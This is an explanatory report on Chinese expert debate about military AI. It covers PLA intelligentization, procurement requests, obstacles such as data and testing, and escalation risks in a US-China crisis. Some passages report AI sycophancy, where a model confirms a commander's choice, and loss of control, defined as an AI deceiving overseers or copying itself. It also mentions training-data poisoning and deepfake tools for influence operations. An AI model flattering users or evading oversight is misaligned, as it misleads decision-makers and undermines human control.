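# Chinese expert debate on military AI risk and on frontier competition versus broad application

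## Who takes part in the Chinese debate, and how far can outsiders read it?

Chinese scholars, officials, military officers and company founders disagree on two questions about artificial intelligence (AI). One is how AI affects the risk of war and catastrophe. Armed forces are building AI into decision-support systems, which give commanders assessments or options but do not use force. They are also building it into autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Some Chinese writers fear that both technologies could speed up a crisis until leaders can no longer stop it. Others worry about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death or lasting damage to whole societies. For example, terrorists might use AI to make a pathogen, or an AI system might escape human control.

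This question is more pressing when nuclear weapons are involved. Strategic stability means that no nuclear power has an incentive to strike first. It depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack, and on NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications), the systems through which leaders receive warning and give nuclear orders.

The other question is whether China should concentrate on frontier models or favour broad application. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by a margin called the frontier gap, which analysts measure in months or in test scores. Broad application, also called diffusion, means using AI across many industries and public services. The government has a programme for this, AI+ (AI Plus), and Chinese developers release many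 of their best models as open-weight, so that anyone may download the trained parameters and run them. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in Shanghai, writing in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), calls the American path "model-centric" and the Chinese one a "general-purpose infrastructure path", without ranking either above the other.

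### The participants and their ties to the state

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has its own experts at the Academy of Military Sciences, which researches strategy and doctrine, and the National Defense University, which teaches senior officers. They write as members of the armed forces. Much of what they publish on AI concerns "intelligentized warfare", the PLA's term for war in which AI shapes sensing, decisions and weapons. In the PLA's account, it follows mechanized and information-based war.

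Research institutes backed by a ministry form a second group. They are a small part of a large field. *Whispering advice, roaring praises* (2024), a study by the Berlin-based China institute MERICS, put the number of active Chinese think tanks at more than 1,900. Two ministry-backed institutes matter most here. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), founded in 1980, is an affiliate of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence service. Chinese media rarely acknowledge the tie, according to an American government profile described in Aftergood's *Chinese Think Tank Profiled by DNI Open Source Center* (2011). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) works under the industry ministry. It tests AI models and publishes long technical reports, including a ranking of AI risks. CAICT and the government are closely connected.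 Its 2025 governance report had four authors, whose affiliations included the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, according to *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* in the translation newsletter ChinAI.

University scholars have more freedom to speak, but they still work within the political system. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as a main channel for policy ideas in the Chinese system, often as advisers to senior Party figures. It adds that university presidents are generally Party officials, so that research priorities stay in line with national objectives. Scholars at Peking University's School of International Studies and Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance in Shanghai belong to this group.

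Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is the centre that foreigners meet most often, and it is fairly open about its official ties. It describes itself as serving "China's foreign policy and national security endeavors", and a deputy secretary of the university's Party committee directs the centre's management committee. In *Support Us*, its appeal to donors, CISS says it runs mainly on donations and invites sponsors to help Chinese scholars "amplify China's voice". It also does commissioned research for the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance, according to the closing note in Xiao and colleagues.

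People move between these types of institution. CISS director Da Wei took his doctorate at CICIR and worked there for over two decades, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Da Wei* profile. CISS also lists Yao Yunzhu, a senior adviser at the China Association of Military Science, alongside its university professors. A label such as "Tsinghua scholar" therefore gives an incomplete picture of someone's institutional ties.

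AI scientists make up a fourth group. Several run state-backed laboratories, including Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, a winner of the Turing Award (computer science's highest prize), has warned Chinese audiences that AI could eliminate humanity. Company founders speak less about risk, but they have access to senior leaders. Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, met Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping after the company released its R1 model in January 2025, as Singer and colleagues recount.

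Finally, Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, reports in English on AI safety in China. It publishes a regular newsletter and a yearly survey of the field, and runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models. Many foreigners follow the subject through its summaries, but Concordia also takes part in the debate. It hosts a safety forum at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference, and one of its staff helped write the first International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that many governments back.

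### How much weight a text carries

Official documents (Party decisions, regulations and white papers) rank highest because the leadership has approved their wording and officials below must work with it. Authoritative commentary comes next. These are explanations that a ministry or a Party newspaper publishes to show how it wants people to understand a document. An example is a commentary by Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory on the national AI safety framework. China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, reported that he called the framework's new emphasis on human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance. The opinion is his, but it carries weight because it appeared on the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

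A study from a ministry-linked institute ranks lower because it is good evidence of what officials are reading but weaker evidence of what they have decided. An individual scholar's article represents only that scholar's views.

Higher-ranking Chinese sources tend to give less detail, which makes the Party leadership's position hard to read. Singer and colleagues trace one phrase from the decision of the Party's Third Plenum in July 2024 through lower-ranking texts. The decision set the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system" without naming the risks, in a passage on matters such as pandemics and cybersecurity. The official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. An opinion article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, then called for research on "frontier safety technology", but its author was an official in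 Jiangsu Province. Quoting only the article could give the impression that the Party leadership had endorsed frontier safety, but it is hard to tell from the decision itself what the leadership endorsed.

A text's intended audience is a separate matter from its official rank. In November 2025 the government released a white paper on arms control, with its first chapter on emerging fields such as AI. The Fudan scholar Jiang Tianjiao explained it to foreigners in an English policy brief, *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*. He presents the white paper as a sign that Beijing wants a more active role in arms control. His reading is well informed, but it is his own, and citing the brief as "China's position" would greatly overstate its authority.

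*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in the newsletter Logogram, offers useful rules for judging how far to trust what a scholar says in public. Prudent people avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and a prominent figure may sometimes repeat a message on instruction. But where the leadership has not settled its view, experts have considerable leeway, and their statements are some guide to what they think. The essay also finds it unlikely that Chinese talk of AI danger is a show for foreigners, because most of the statements it covers come from Chinese speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad.

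This seems right, but it rules out only one motive. According to the same essay, some scientists may want to be counted among the world's farsighted technologists, and Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua veteran who stresses safety, is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security. Spending is a better check than words. By that measure, Zhou's laboratory has backed its director's warnings, since it does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities, while Huang's academy has produced little safety research.

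### An essay for Americans and an article for officers

Qi Haotian of Peking University wrote an English essay on military AI for the collection by Xiao and colleagues. CISS published the collection in June 2026, a month after Xi and President Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI. The introduction presents the collection as a contribution to that dialogue, and Qi accordingly devotes much of his essay to shared dangers and channels for managing them. He also describes what each country has done to restrain itself. For the United States, he cites a Defense Department directive that binds the American military and requires senior review of certain weapons before development and again before fielding. For China, he cites a governance initiative and a position paper, both addressed to other governments, and names no comparable rule inside the PLA.

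Qi does more than reassure his readers. He writes that neither side is willing to look weak in military AI and that both want to shift the balance in their own favour, which makes the rivalry worse than an ordinary security dilemma. But his writing reveals little about what the PLA intends to buy.

People who write for Chinese military journals are addressing officers and planners. They have to explain what Chinese forces lack and how AI might supply it, and they don't need to persuade Americans. Qi lists compressed decision time first among the risks because it makes escalation more likely, but an officer who agrees with Qi on every fact may see it as the reason to build the system. Military articles have their own slant too, because a writer who wants money for a programme benefits from making the enemy look formidable.

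### Words that do not translate cleanly

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety (freedom from accidents) and security (protection against enemies). ChinAI translates it as "safety/security" and leaves the choice to the reader. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to carry out 安全 evaluations, which Singer and colleagues explain are mainly meant to keep out politically sensitive content. Translating this as "China requires safety tests for AI" would be accurate but would mislead most English readers. Conversely, a 2021 paper that Huang Tiejun co-wrote has "security risks" in its English title but is about what English-speaking researchers call AI safety: opaque models, unreliable algorithms and machines that evade control.

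A Chinese organization's English name can differ in meaning from its Chinese one. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, under the English name China AI Safety and Development Association. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", with development before safety.

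通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) is even harder to translate. It is the usual translation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work a person can, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which describes any current chatbot. When Huang predicts machines that can do anything humans can do, the meaning is clear from the context, but in a government plan it often isn't. Lu, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, so a translator who writes "AGI" in such a document may be adding an ambition that its drafters never stated.

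CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have tried to reduce such misunderstandings. Since 2019 they have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, that is, unofficial talks between scholars, former officials and retired officers of different countries. Each team wrote its own glossary. Brookings (2024) published the American one in August 2024 and added terms in March 2025 and January 2026. The Chinese team produced *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) and then two supplements on risk. At the session behind *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) the teams proposed 20 terms and exchanged definitions of nine. China Daily, paraphrasing Colin Kahl of the American team, called the result a "shared glossary", which overstates it. There are two lists, and Brookings stresses that its definitions are not official.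 Some entries differ in ways that matter:

| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself | The system does not pursue the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |
| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator | They follow a 2022 government paper that separates "unacceptable" weapons from "acceptable" ones under human control |
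| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions, know enough to judge legality, and have training and a tested weapon | Not an official military term; humans confirm critical steps, such as verifying the target and launching the strike |

A weapon in the Chinese "unacceptable" class is lethal, acts with no human involvement, cannot be stopped once activated, kills indiscriminately, and learns beyond what people can predict. A drone that picks its own targets but obeys a recall order is therefore probably not in this class, though it is an autonomous weapon as the American glossary defines the term.

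Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) also has more than one meaning. In frontier safety it means an AI system acting against its operators' intent in a way they cannot stop, while in military use it means a conflict or a weapon escaping command. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, found no established Chinese definition of the term as applied to AI when he wrote *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). His entry also includes extremists learning from AI how to build nuclear or biological weapons, which English-speaking specialists would call misuse. Counting every Chinese warning about 失控 as a warning about rogue AI will therefore overstate the number of such warnings.

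The meaning of "catastrophic" also varies. The American experts set a threshold of permanent harm to at least 20 percent of a nation's population or the loss of half its infrastructure or livable environment. The Chinese safety framework that Li quotes refers to threats to humanity's survival and development and gives no number. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, a *China Daily* article, CISS fellow Dong (2025) argues that countries and companies compete to define AI risk in ways that suit them.

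### What stays out of sight

Some of the debate happens in documents that outsiders do not normally see. In May 2020 the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, described an internal CICIR report warning that hostility after the coronavirus outbreak could lead to confrontation with the United States (Lee 2020, *China's think tanks*). The leak shows that an institute with a public journal also gives its sponsors franker assessments. Outsiders do not know what CICIR or the PLA's academies have written about AI in such reports.

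Dissent is also hard to find because people who disagree with a settled policy mostly keep quiet, and censors can remove what the others publish. Private conversation used to fill part of the gap, but MERICS reports that open discussion with officials has become rarer. That leaves think-tank delegations as one of the main channels, and their members are aware that they speak as representatives. A lack of public objection to a policy such as AI+ is therefore poor evidence that specialists agree with it.

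Foreigners narrow the view further when they choose what to translate and study. ChinAI translated the CAICT report because its readers voted for it over "The People who Resist AI", an article the translator himself preferred. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command* (2023) is a standard English guide to Chinese writing on AI in nuclear decisions. The European Leadership Network commissioned it with money from the US State Department's arms control bureau, on the subject that worried the sponsors. Chinese articles on tank maintenance or hospital software lack such sponsors, though they may be better evidence of how AI spreads through the country.

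## What do Chinese military writers want from AI, and what do they doubt?

The PLA has made intelligentized warfare its goal. Xi urged the armed forces to speed up "intelligentization" at the 2017 Party Congress, and the country's 14th Five-Year Plan repeated the instruction. But Bresnick (2024) points out in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that the PLA has released no official guidance on the concept and deliberately keeps its definitions vague. Outsiders therefore infer its meaning from articles by officers and defence engineers and, more recently, from the PLA's purchasing notices. Bresnick's employer, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, has done much of this work.

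### From sensor to strike

Chinese strategists picture future war as a contest between whole systems of sensors, networks, commanders and weapons. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains two concepts that follow from this view. In "system destruction warfare", the PLA would paralyse an enemy by striking critical points such as communication networks, sensors and command posts. In "multi-domain precision warfare", it would use AI to help find and hit these weak points.

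Chinese authors expect AI to speed up every stage of an attack, from detecting the target to assessing the damage. If an enemy warship approached Taiwan, for example, satellites, drones, radar and underwater microphones would each collect some of the data about it. Software would merge the data, remove background clutter and track the ship. A decision-support system would then show the commander where the ship was likely to go and which weapons could reach it. Uncrewed aircraft and boats, many of them cheap enough to lose, would relay its position, jam its radar or attack it, and other software would assess the damage from their images. Some of the writers Bresnick read also expect autonomous machines to leave far fewer people on the battlefield.

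The PLA also wants to influence what the enemy believes. It calls this field the cognitive domain, meaning the emotions, perceptions, values and reasoning behind people's decisions. Operations in this domain can begin in peacetime. Probasco and colleagues describe Chinese efforts to cast doubt on Taiwan's elections and to use military drills, and the messages that accompany them, to persuade its people that resistance would be futile. According to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organization, experts at the Academy of Military Sciences think generative AI could produce text and video that undermine an adversary's morale.

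### A remedy for inexperience

China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so almost none of its serving officers have commanded troops in combat. Many armed forces are buying decision-support systems, but Probasco and colleagues find that the PLA especially values them as a way to make up for weaknesses it sees in its officer corps. An inexperienced commander could use the software to predict an opponent's likely next move and identify possible responses. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article by the same three researchers, claims that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and fear that a fast-moving conflict would overwhelm it. The article quotes no Chinese leader to this effect, so the claim is best read as the researchers' inference.

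Researchers at the PLA's National Defense University expect large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to speed up intelligence analysis and weapons development, according to GovExec (2025). The PLA also hopes that these models will produce realistic scenarios for training officers, with far less time and manpower than it needs now. It already has a computer wargaming system called "War Skull", which is in its second generation.

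Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi was formerly at the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces. In 2017 he called intelligentization a rare chance to "overtake on the curve", as a racing driver passes a rival on a bend. The phrase fits a military that expects to stay behind the United States if it develops in the same way.

But the lack of wars also leaves the PLA short of data for training AI. Chinese authors in Bresnick's sample complain that exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a system trained on them may behave differently in a war. Some doubt that any amount of data could give a machine combat experience. If they are right, AI will help inexperienced officers least in situations that call for combat experience.

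### Seven obstacles

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed barriers to building or using it. PLA members wrote 20 of the 59, and staff of defence companies and research organizations wrote 16. Another 12 came from universities outside the PLA, and the rest had other authors or gave no affiliation. The barriers they describe fall into seven categories.

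| Obstacle | What the authors describe | What they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | AI handles narrow tasks, fails when conditions change and gives no reasons for its output | More testing; at least one author urges caution in use |
| Data | Some records exist only on paper, and the services struggle to share what they have | Methods that learn from small samples; simulated data; help from commercial data firms |
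| Network security | Intruders could tamper with algorithms or contaminate training data unnoticed | Networks that trust no user by default; blockchain records |
| Sensors | Chinese sensors trail the best foreign ones, and underwater detection is weak | Industrial policy; large numbers of sensors to offset low quality |
| Communications | Links lack capacity for drone video, enemies can jam them, and signals travel poorly under water | 5G; networks that reorganize themselves; more autonomy for drones |
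| Standards | Development goes on in "scattered and chaotic conditions", so systems do not fit together | Common rules for data, algorithms and parts |
| Testing | Nobody can test a weapon in every wartime situation, and trials are expensive | Standard datasets; simulation; dedicated test sites |

American officers would recognize several of these problems, especially trust, communications and network security. Bresnick thinks that data, sensors, standards and testing may be bigger problems for the PLA than for other forces. Testing is especially difficult for drone swarms because testing each drone alone is not enough. Engineers also have to test the whole swarm, together with its network and sensors.

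The list probably makes the PLA look somewhat worse than it is. Open criticism of the armed forces can damage a career in China, so Bresnick counted recommendations as evidence of weakness, even where the author admitted none. This is reasonable, but an engineer who recommends better sensors may only want what every armed force wants. Some authors also stand to gain from describing weaknesses. The harshest account of Chinese sensors came from the vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance, who then asked for government funding. Most of the authors, including some in uniform, would not know about the PLA's most secret projects or could not write about them.

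Bresnick's sample ends in December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and nearly all of it predates the October 2022 American export controls on advanced chips. The claim that AI can only do specific tasks with clear boundaries is much less convincing now. According to the security company Recorded Future (2025), the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely adapted both foreign and Chinese language models for intelligence work by 2025, and the PLA had probably bought such tools. The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese researchers also claim to have made AI for air combat less opaque, though developers' claims still need outside testing.

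Better models have not solved the PLA's data problem. In 2026, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul still listed classified images of military equipment and the electromagnetic signatures of radars and weapons among the datasets the PLA largely lacks. A language model cannot learn these from the public internet.

### What the PLA has asked companies to build

For the *Wish List* report, Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. In these documents, the PLA describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. The researchers translated them with a language model, then read a large subset and checked those translations against the Chinese originals. The report focuses on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting, and mostly leaves robots and autonomous vehicles for later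 studies.

Some requests are very ambitious. One is for a system that would control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others are for software that would predict social unrest abroad from news, social media and business data, or calculate a satellite's orbit precisely enough to track it. Many requests concern the sea, where American submarines worry the PLA. It wants AI to recognize vessels by their sound, map water temperatures that affect sonar and help torpedoes home in on their targets.

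For the cognitive domain, one buyer wanted a deepfake system with a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, and tools for swapping faces in video. Another wanted portable deepfake equipment for Tibet. The PLA is also preparing to have deepfakes used against it, since one request was for a detector with four detection models.

Much of the list is routine. The PLA asked for weather and tide forecasts, number-plate readers, and a way to tell from a phone's payment records whether its owner gambles. One order for base security included more than 1,000 cameras.

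Most of the requests had small budgets, and many gave companies only three to six months. That is enough time to adapt an existing product, but hardly enough to develop and properly test a new targeting system. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA is trying out many prototypes and expects some to fail. They found no request for a major weapons system. The PLA appears to have published the notices partly to attract commercial firms that had never worked for it.

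A request shows that some part of the PLA wanted a product and was prepared to pay for it, but not that a company won the contract, that the product worked or that any unit learned to use it. Probasco and colleagues say that their data cannot measure adoption. Some of the wording is also ambiguous, because the Chinese term for "target detection" can refer to ordinary object recognition. The absence of a request does little to prove that the PLA doesn't want something, since secret programmes do not appear in public notices. Other researchers cannot easily check the collection, because the documents are no longer online and the report omits citations to individual ones, which it considers sensitive.

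The *Foreign Affairs* article makes the bolder claim that "the PLA is delivering", but its example is swarms of attack drones that the PLA "is developing", which may never reach a unit. The requests are much better evidence of the PLA's priorities, and on these they support the journal articles. The PLA has been trying to buy undersea sensing, data fusion, network defence and ways of moving data between incompatible networks, all of which its writers said it lacked. An army seldom advertises for what it already has in good order, so the requests also suggest that these gaps remained open in 2023 and 2024.

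### The American yardstick

Chinese authors have used the United States as a benchmark for military AI since they began writing about it. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* covers all 140 articles in China's largest academic database that were published between 1988 and 2022 and have both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. The first, by Qian Xiaojiang, described American decision-support software and told Chinese readers to feel some urgency. Ninety of the articles mention the United States, whose name appears more often than those of all other countries combined.

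Few people in China's defence community wrote about the subject again until 2015. In late 2014 the American defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, had announced the "Third Offset", a strategy for preserving American military superiority through new technology. Chinese authors took it as a plan to widen America's military lead. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Se-dol at Go, and the White House issued two reports on AI. China's State Council published a national AI plan in July 2017. *The US Factor* presents the Chinese plan as an imitation of the American one, and the two have much in common, although some Chinese AI programmes began before 2016.

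Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University explained in 2016 why an American lead in AI frightened him more than earlier American leads. An army can catch up in mechanization by replacing its equipment, and in information technology with more time and patience. With intelligentization, he wrote, "we may never catch up, because war may not give you time". On this view, waiting until the technology is proven is dangerous because the other side may have won by then. The same reasoning makes almost any American announcement a case for more Chinese spending. Wang Li drew that conclusion in 2017 and called for vigorous development of military AI. He works for the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, which would presumably get some of the work.

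*Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, an earlier CSET study of 58 articles from 2016 to 2020, found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes relying on outdated or inaccurate projections. The study compared this to American fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The experts often cited the supposed gap as a reason to invest faster. American politicians and commentators meanwhile say that China is winning, and each side's alarm adds to the other's.

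The number of mentions may partly reflect how much the American armed forces publish about themselves, and searching titles for "intelligent" and "military" over-represents enthusiasts. But Bresnick used a different search and also found that most authors put the United States ahead. The bigger weakness of this evidence is that all three studies stop by the end of 2022, so they cannot show whether DeepSeek's success in 2025 made Chinese officers more confident.

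Li Hao and Du Yanbo doubted the case for hurrying. In the magazine *Military Digest* in 2022, they argued that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI and a vivid imagination would harm the PLA's modernization and lead to "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". *The US Factor* found little other caution of this kind in the 140 articles it reviewed.

### How a system could mislead its users

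Chinese authors often complain that AI is opaque. Modern AI learns from examples and cannot explain its reasoning as a staff officer would, so a commander has no good way to judge its advice. Some writers in Bresnick's sample fear that commanders will therefore ignore sound recommendations, while others fear "automation bias", the habit of accepting whatever the computer suggests. Training officers to trust the machine more would help with the first problem but worsen the second, unless they also learn when it is likely to be wrong.

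Data are another problem. A model trained on too few examples generalizes poorly, and combat produces examples that nobody can label with confidence, because battle is confusing and the enemy is trying to deceive. An opponent can also attack the model directly, for example by slipping false material into its training data or by presenting it with an "adversarial sample", an input designed to make it err. Chinese authors also worry that older tricks such as camouflage and decoys will still fool their own side's sensors. If decision-support systems read public news and social media, as those in the PLA's requests do, an enemy could mislead them by flooding those sources with false reports.

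Since 2022 the complaints have begun to include faults specific to language models. On 9 June 2026 the armed forces' newspaper, *PLA Daily*, warned about "AI sycophancy", the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear even when the facts contradict it (Liu 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. According to the *PLA Daily* article, a sycophantic model could confirm a commander's existing choice, leave out the alternatives and make miscalculation more likely. This is a serious objection to the hope that AI will make up for weak officers, because a flattering model would strengthen a poor commander's confidence in his own judgement.

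Another warning came from Zhang Xianzhe, an engineer at the Chengdu Aircraft Research and Design Institute, part of the state aerospace group AVIC. The institute designed the J-20 stealth fighter and is working on its successor, the J-36. Zhang's paper appeared on 20 June 2026 in *Information Studies: Theory & Application*, a journal that the state arms maker Norinco runs. The *South China Morning Post* reported on it, and foreign outlets including RBC-Ukraine and the Turkish newspaper Sözcü then covered the story.

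Zhang accepts that language models are good at sifting large volumes of data and analysing weapons, but they also make things up. A model may invent an aircraft's length, payload, speed or combat radius, or give the wrong range and frequency band for a radar. Engineers start from such figures when they design a fighter, because they shape it to evade particular radars and missiles. An error missed at the start could become a defect in the finished aircraft. According to *Sözcü*'s account of the argument, a model used in intelligence work could invent bases and troop movements, which could then enter simulations and distort the whole estimate of an enemy's strength.

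Zhang considers human review only a partial answer because people cannot verify every detail as the volume of output grows. The paper recommends restricting models to trusted military data, linking them to searchable databases, writing more precise instructions and having different AI systems check one another. The last idea is the least reassuring because systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

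In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship after a chatbot misidentified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to a CNN report cited by Feng (2026) in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*.

Zhang's own institute still works with language models. According to the South China Morning Post, it started a project with Northwestern Polytechnical University in which a model directs drones that attack enemy radar and communications, and in tests the model made better decisions than experienced human experts. The two positions are compatible because engineers know whether a drone succeeded in a test, whereas an analyst who reads an invented radar frequency may have nothing to check it against.

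### Too weak, or too dangerous?

Most of these doubts are about performance, including poor data, weak sensors, jammed links and invented specifications. The writers who raise them think AI will not work well enough, and they want to improve it. Zhang's paper, for example, is a guide to using language models more safely in weapons analysis. These writers usually ask for more research, better standards and larger budgets, so it would be a mistake to count them as supporters of restraint.

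Other doubts would remain even if every system worked as intended. Accurate sensors and fast weapons might tempt a country to strike first in a crisis, and terrorists might obtain good equipment. In the CSET study of 58 articles, the experts particularly feared that American AI would succeed and overwhelm China's air defences or leave Chinese leaders less time to respond to an attack.

The two concerns overlap when an unreliable weapon starts a fight nobody wanted, but they can be distinguished by whether better engineering would help. It would reduce the danger that a drone attacks its own side or mistakes a fishing boat for a warship. But it would not reassure an officer who fears that the other side's AI will find and destroy his missiles, and it might well make his position worse.

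Most of the scholars Bresnick cites think emerging technologies could damage strategic stability. They appear to favour building AI systems anyway, because they see them as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war.

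## How do Chinese scholars think AI could turn a crisis into a war?

Chinese military theorists have long written that a skilled commander can steer a crisis and gain from it, which they call "war situation control". PLA guidance from 2013 described measured escalation as a useful way to reach political goals. In *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, a Lawfare review of more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future war, Bresnick (2024) found that many of China's defence experts don't share the theorists' confidence.

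Most of the Chinese scholars surveyed worked for the PLA or the defence industry. Nearly every article that dealt with escalation predicted that AI would make it harder to stop. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology expected crises to become less predictable and harder to control, to the point where they might start wars. Others feared that autonomous systems could push both sides towards "infinite escalation", or that conventional fighting would turn nuclear more easily.

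These warnings deserve some weight because many of the writers belonged to organizations that would build or use the systems. But Bresnick saw no sign that Beijing would soon change its official guidance on crises, and its conduct had not become more cautious either. Chinese officials cut off military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023, they did not answer calls from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. The review dates from September 2024 and discusses doctrinal texts from 2013 and 2020, so a change in planners' thinking could take years to appear in print.

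### One collision, several ways to misread it

Suppose an American and a Chinese patrol boat, both uncrewed, collide at night near a disputed reef in the South China Sea. The American boat sinks, but nobody is hurt.

With older equipment, each commander might have taken hours to establish what had happened. In this hypothetical case, software on both sides tracks every vessel nearby, marks some as threats and proposes a response within seconds. The Chinese commander can reject the proposal, but he assumes that the American commander has similar software and that waiting may mean losing more boats. Qi Haotian describes this loss of decision time in the collection by Xiao and colleagues.

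Speed can also help in a crisis, because leaders may have more time to talk if software helps them understand an incident sooner. Dong Ting of CISS recalls in the same collection that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to President John F. Kennedy took close to twelve hours to receive and decode. Both governments came to see such delays as a danger. Qi's fear is most convincing where weapons become faster but communication between governments does not, and Austin's unanswered calls suggest that this could easily happen.

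Software can also get the facts wrong. Suppose the Chinese system compares the American boat's last turn with its training data and labels it an attack run. The officer on duty cannot tell whether the label reflects a real pattern or a poor match. Qi fears that opaque algorithms and unreliable data will cause misjudgements of this kind. In *China and AI-Military Integration*, a survey of Chinese writing, Yuan (2026) of the University of Sydney adds that neither side can work out how the other's system reached its conclusion or what it will do next.

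CNN reported that American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship after a chatbot misidentified its cargo. If that account is right, the incident is a partial precedent because an AI error prompted military preparations, though it was a long way from war.

A fake video could then appear online within the hour, seeming to show the Chinese boat turning to ram the American one. Dong points out that anyone can make a convincing video in minutes, while experts need days or weeks to verify it. Where trust is low, people assume the worst about anything unclear, and a leader can hardly ask an angry public to wait. AI therefore "collapses the time between suspicion and conviction". Dong cites no case in which a fake video brought the two governments close to fighting. Governments can also check a video against their own recordings and satellite images, so the danger may come more from public pressure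 than from deceived officials.

A fault in the Chinese boat's steering software caused the hypothetical collision. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, warns that governments will find it harder to tell a malfunction from unintended escalation or a deliberate attack as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque. The boat has no captain whom superiors could question, so the only record is a data log. The Americans could not verify the log and might reasonably suspect that Beijing had edited it.

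In a similar case in space, satellites from Starlink, the internet network run by the American company SpaceX, twice came unusually close to China's space station. Jiang writes that the intent behind these approaches remains unknown. The incidents caused suspicion and complaints but no use of force, and nothing suggests that an AI error caused them. They support the claim that governments read hostile intent into the movements of machines, but they don't show that this leads to war.

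### A race that reassurance would not stop

In the invented case, each navy had hurried its boats into service because the other was doing the same. Qi expects this pattern to continue, with each side seeing the other's new deployments as pressure and responding with equal or greater investment. Some of the articles that Bresnick reviewed add that countries in a hurry may field systems before testing them properly. Competition would then produce more of the malfunctions and misreadings that could start a crisis.

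As a result, Qi writes, the two countries may "win the race but lose security". This sounds like what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which two states want only to be safe. One buys weapons for defence, the other cannot be sure of its motives and buys weapons too, and both end up less secure. In principle, reassurance could end the buildup if each state could prove that it was content with the existing balance.

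Qi thinks this rivalry is worse because both countries want to change the balance in their own favour. If he is right, greater openness alone would not end the race, because it would confirm each country's suspicions about the other's intentions.

Qi offers no direct evidence about motives. Chinese officials deny wanting an arms race, and the American armed forces say they aim to preserve an advantage they already have. But a weaker country is unlikely to accept its rival's advantage as a fair balance, and the PLA's hope of "overtaking on the curve" fits Qi's account well. His proposals are also consistent with it, since the channel he suggests for clarifying AI incidents would limit the damage from the rivalry without ending it.

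### From a lost boat to nuclear deterrence

How far an incident spreads depends on what the AI is connected to, and Qi distinguishes three levels. At the tactical level, AI makes individual weapons and units faster and more precise. He considers this one of the most direct and intense areas of competition, but its effects usually stay local. At the theatre level, software combines information from several military services and assigns weapons across a region. Both sides can then act quickly with large forces, and a battle may move too fast for commanders to keep up or, in Qi's word, "seduce" them into escalating. At the strategic level, AI affects nuclear deterrence itself.

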